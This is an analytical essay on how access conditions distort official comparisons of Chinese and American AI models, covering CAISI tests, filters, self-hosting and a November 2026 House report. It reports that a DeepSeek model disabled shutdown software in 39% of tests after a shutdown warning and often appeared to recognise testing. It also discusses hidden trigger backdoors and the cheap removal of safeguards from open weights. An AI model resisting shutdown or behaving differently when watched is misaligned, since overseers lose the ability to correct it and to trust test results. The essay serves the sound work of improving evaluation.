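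A tester can detect a fairly small effect by comparing the channels task by task. Suppose a model attempts 489 software tasks on both the API and the tester's servers, solving 30 only on the API and 10 only on the servers. The API score is 20/489 ≈ 4.1 points higher, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Comparing two separate scores with standard errors of 2 points each would give a standard error of 2.8 points on the difference, too large to distinguish 4.1 points from chance with much confidence.

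Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 through DeepSeek's API, without funding or special access from the company, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when told to allow it. Someone would have to repeat the tests on the weights to find out whether DeepSeek's service affected those rates.

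Fangcun tested from 4 to 25 October, and DeepSeek released the model partway through, on 17 October. Before the release, Fangcun was presumably testing the older versions it used for comparison. Anyone testing through an API should record the model version for every run.

CAISI gave no reason for avoiding the Chinese APIs, but a government has good reason to be cautious because the developer would receive every test question, including hacking tasks that reveal the government's concerns. Testers can limit what they reveal by sending only public benchmarks.

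The newer obstacle is legal. A Homeland Security order excludes DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agency systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. CAISI sits in a civilian agency, so it would need to know whether the order allows testing. A ban with no exception for research could stop it from running even downloaded weights. AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* reports that one proposed ban on AI from foreign adversaries included such an exception. If the law prevents CAISI from using a Chinese API, a university or a foreign institute could run the public tests instead.

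### American open-weight models on the same servers

CAISI could also run an American open-weight model on the servers it uses for Chinese ones. It would then access both models the same way, with the same serving software and staff. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation included gpt-oss, but CAISI didn't say how it ran the model.

Testing an American open-weight model as well would add only a modest cost, because CAISI already had H200, B200 and B300 data-centre chips for its GLM-5.2 tests. Yet the main table of capability scores from that assessment includes no American open-weight model.

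The main weakness of comparing only open-weight models is the choice of American models. Uren (2026) names Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab among the American companies that have published weights, but judges their models worse than the Chinese ones (*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). A Chinese lead over these models would not show how Chinese models compare with GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview.

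CAISI can still use weak models to check its set-up by running models from both countries both self-hosted and through an API. If moving to an API adds 4 points to gpt-oss and 4 to a DeepSeek model, self-hosting lowers both scores equally and the gap between them is sound. If the API adds nothing to gpt-oss but 6 points to the DeepSeek model, CAISI has probably hosted the DeepSeek model badly. CAISI would need to test several models from each country, because some formats are harder to serve than others and a single pair could give a misleading result.

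### Every model with and without filters

In July, CAISI used both filtered and unfiltered versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If it had put the biology questions to both versions, it could have measured how much of the American models' caution came from training. Nothing in CAISI's assessment suggests that it did. Its agreements with the developers may have restricted its use of the unfiltered versions, but otherwise the access it already had was enough for this test.

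In an invented example, GLM-5.2 answers 60% of the dangerous questions, an American model answers 40% with its filters off, and the public version of that model answers 5%. Training then accounts for 20 points of the 55-point difference, and filters account for the other 35. A company that plans to add its own filter to GLM-5.2 would care mainly about the 20 points due to training.

CAISI ran ten ExploitBench tasks with filters on and published how many messages each model completed before a refusal or a block. If it also published how many flags each model had captured by then, readers could compare what an attacker gets from GPT-5.5's public version with what an attacker gets from GLM-5.2.

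For open-weight models, the tester would add the same standard filter to each and run the safeguard tests again. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 only without added filters. A standard filter would give self-hosting companies a more realistic estimate of the protection they could achieve, though the result would depend on the filter. One designed mainly for English might miss requests in Chinese, and an overcautious one could score well by blocking harmless work. The tester should also run ordinary tasks through the filter and publish how many it blocks. Since OpenAI and Anthropic can tune their filters to their own models, a generic filter might also understate the protection Z.ai could achieve with its own.

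An attacker with a private copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. In the foreword to their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China put the computing cost of doing this to Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars, which a government can easily afford. CAISI left trained refusals in place in every model it tested, but OpenAI has given UK AISI variants with certain guardrails removed. An institute could test such a variant against a Chinese model with its refusals removed, and so compare the two models' abilities with little interference from safeguards. It would have to check that removing the safeguards hadn't damaged either model.

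### A check by the developer before publication

No official comparison describes letting a Chinese developer check the set-up. Z.ai's engineers might quickly notice a wrong template or a tool parser that discards valid calls. CAISI's check against published scores would miss some of these faults, because it used tests without tools.

The testers could let the developer check the test without revealing the secret questions. They could send it the settings, software versions and exact weights, along with the scores and a few full transcripts from a public benchmark. They could allow two weeks for a reply, rerun the tests if the developer finds a real fault, and publish the developer's objections with their own response. The American developers should get the same offer.

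A developer invited to correct the test setup may lobby for settings that favor its model. Testers can guard against this by accepting only changes that ordinary users could make and by also publishing the score from before the correction. The developer may also ignore the invitation, but it then can't reasonably object that it wasn't consulted.

Hacking tests need more care, because a transcript may reveal a flaw that nobody has fixed. Chinese rules govern how companies disclose such flaws, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Z.ai published a ledger of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said future findings would go through state databases. A government that sent Z.ai a transcript containing an unpatched flaw might therefore be revealing that flaw to the Chinese state. ExploitBench transcripts are safer to share,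 because each task starts from a flaw that already has a patch.

### Secret questions and closed models

The developer of a closed model may see held-out questions sent through its API, while the developer of a self-hosted model doesn't see them. Removing this difference requires running the closed model somewhere its developer can't read the traffic. The developer could install a copy on isolated government servers, or on machines that neither side can inspect alone.

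Both arrangements are demanding. The government would have to protect some of the most valuable files in the industry, and the developer's engineers would have to get the model running without seeing the questions. If the engineers failed, set-up errors would hurt the American model's results, which is now a risk only for the Chinese models.

NIST has announced a programme that will give researchers a "sequestered testbed environment" for evaluations. Evaluators could use it to hold access constant if American developers agreed to put their closed models in it.

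A cheaper method is to write new questions for each comparison and send them to all the models in the same week, so that any exposure comes too late to affect that comparison. The questions have to be retired afterward, and writing a new set of hard software tasks every few months would strain an office with CAISI's budget. The institute would also need to reuse some questions between rounds to measure trends.

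The House Appropriations Committee's draft bill for 2027 asks the State Department to compare Chinese and American AI on "independent, publicly available benchmarks", the South China Morning Post reports. Anyone can check a public test, but developers can also train their models on it. If an institute publishes results from public and secret tests that are equally hard, a markedly lower score on the secret test may suggest that the model was trained on the public one.

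### A range instead of one number

Even without new access, an institute can show how much its conclusion depends on its assumptions. The table does this for Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the set of hacking puzzles. The first row gives CAISI's scores, and the other rows use invented access effects.

| Assumption | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as published, with Opus 4.8's filters off | 48.4 | 39.3 | 9.1 |
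| Self-hosting errors cost GLM-5.2 3 points | 48.4 | 42.3 | 6.1 |
| Trained refusals cost Opus 4.8 3 points | 51.4 | 39.3 | 12.1 |
| Public filters block a tenth of the puzzles Opus 4.8 would solve | 43.6 | 39.3 | 4.3 |

The last row describes what customers get and the others describe ability, so an institute shouldn't merge them into one range. The range for ability is about 6 to 12 points. Chance adds more uncertainty than the spread of that range. If the published errors of 3.0 and 2.9 points are independent, the 95% margin on the 9.1-point lead is about 8 points either way.

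CAISI took a small step in this direction when it disclosed how much GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell without Z.ai's prompt. The shaded bands on its progress charts show only which straight trend lines fit the measured abilities, so they would be just as narrow if the same access problem had lowered every Chinese score.

An institute that reports a range has to choose the assumptions behind it, and a wide enough set of assumptions can make any finding look doubtful. It should base them on measurements where it can, such as the difference in the same model's results between two access channels. UK AISI's range of "four to seven months" reflects differences between models and tests, not between assumptions about access.

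### What evaluation guidance covers

In its guidance, CAISI recommends that evaluators disclose test configurations when they can't share the transcripts of a private test. NIST has also announced a list of key practices and open questions from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, a group of government testing institutes.

OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of standardisation between UK AISI and CAISI, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. The companies have a commercial interest in facing one set of tests instead of several, but readers of the results would benefit too. A shared harness wouldn't be enough to hold access constant, because two institutes can run identical software on differently filtered versions of a model.

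An easy first step would be to publish a short access statement for each model, listing the exact version, the test dates, the access route, the state of the filters and trained refusals, the reasoning setting, and who could read the questions. CAISI's July assessment already gives most of this information for GLM-5.2 and less for the American models. UK AISI's study of the lag gives very little of it for any model.

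### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, two House committees released a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. It also examined where the models come from and how they were trained, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

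The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner base part of their warning on official tests. They write in the foreword that NIST identified the model from Zhipu, Z.ai's former name, as the most "cyber capable" open-weight model to date. In July, CAISI concluded more cautiously that GLM-5.2 "probably" had the highest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release, and within a week CAISI and UK AISI had found Kimi K3 ahead of it. The committees' statement directly follows a claim about Z.ai's newest model, evidently GLM-5.3, which the July tests didn't cover. NIST may have reached a later finding about that model, but the July results can't support their statement.

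The committees also write that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly hacking. Their main example is an American developer's report that Z.ai's newest model builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That example suggests a lag of about five months, only slightly less than six. CAISI had already estimated a four-month lag in hacking for GLM-5.2.

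Differences in access also affect the report's cost figures. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token through an API, but Uren notes that they did not evaluate self-hosting costs. So the figure doesn't apply to companies that run the weights themselves.

The report's fifth finding challenges evaluators most directly: Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren calls the report's treatment of specific risks "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect. Officials also fear hidden backdoors in Chinese models, but nobody has solid evidence of them, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

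The general claim is still reasonable. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request contains a rare trigger, found in one test prompt out of 10,000. The chance that 1,000 random prompts would include it at least once is:

**1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%**

Raising the chance to 95% would take about 30,000 prompts. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and Fangcun warned that DeepSeek's model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

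Neither problem is specific to China, and both are easier to investigate in an open-weight model. A tester can send a downloaded model millions of prompts, read all its written reasoning and examine its internal workings. The same tester may get only a limited number of requests and a summary of the reasoning from a closed American model. If testers find hidden behaviour more often in Chinese models, part of the reason could be that they can search those models more thoroughly.

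Tests of the original weights also have limited value for models derived from them, so an evaluator who wants to know how Cursor behaves has to test it directly. The committees warn in the foreword that each derivative carries the original model's training and behaviour. But the AI company CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that it didn't always show the same censorship, Semafor reports. CTGT sells customised models, so it has an interest in that result. Training a model on another model's answers is also different from modifying the original's weights, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5 to build Cursor.

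*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees make 12 recommendations, including systematic evaluation of Chinese models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they also call for a national open-weight programme with public computing power and "shared evaluation infrastructure". The programme is meant to help American developers, but testers could also use its servers to run both countries' open-weight models under the same conditions. If it produced a strong American model, testers would have a much better candidate than gpt-oss for the bottom-left cell of the table.

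The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal information systems and contract work. To evaluate those models systematically, the government would need to exempt testers and their contractors.

Democrats won the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the two Republican chairmen will lose control of the agenda in January 2027. But members of both parties have supported official comparisons. When CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi urged it to benchmark Chinese models against American ones, according to the House Select Committee on China.
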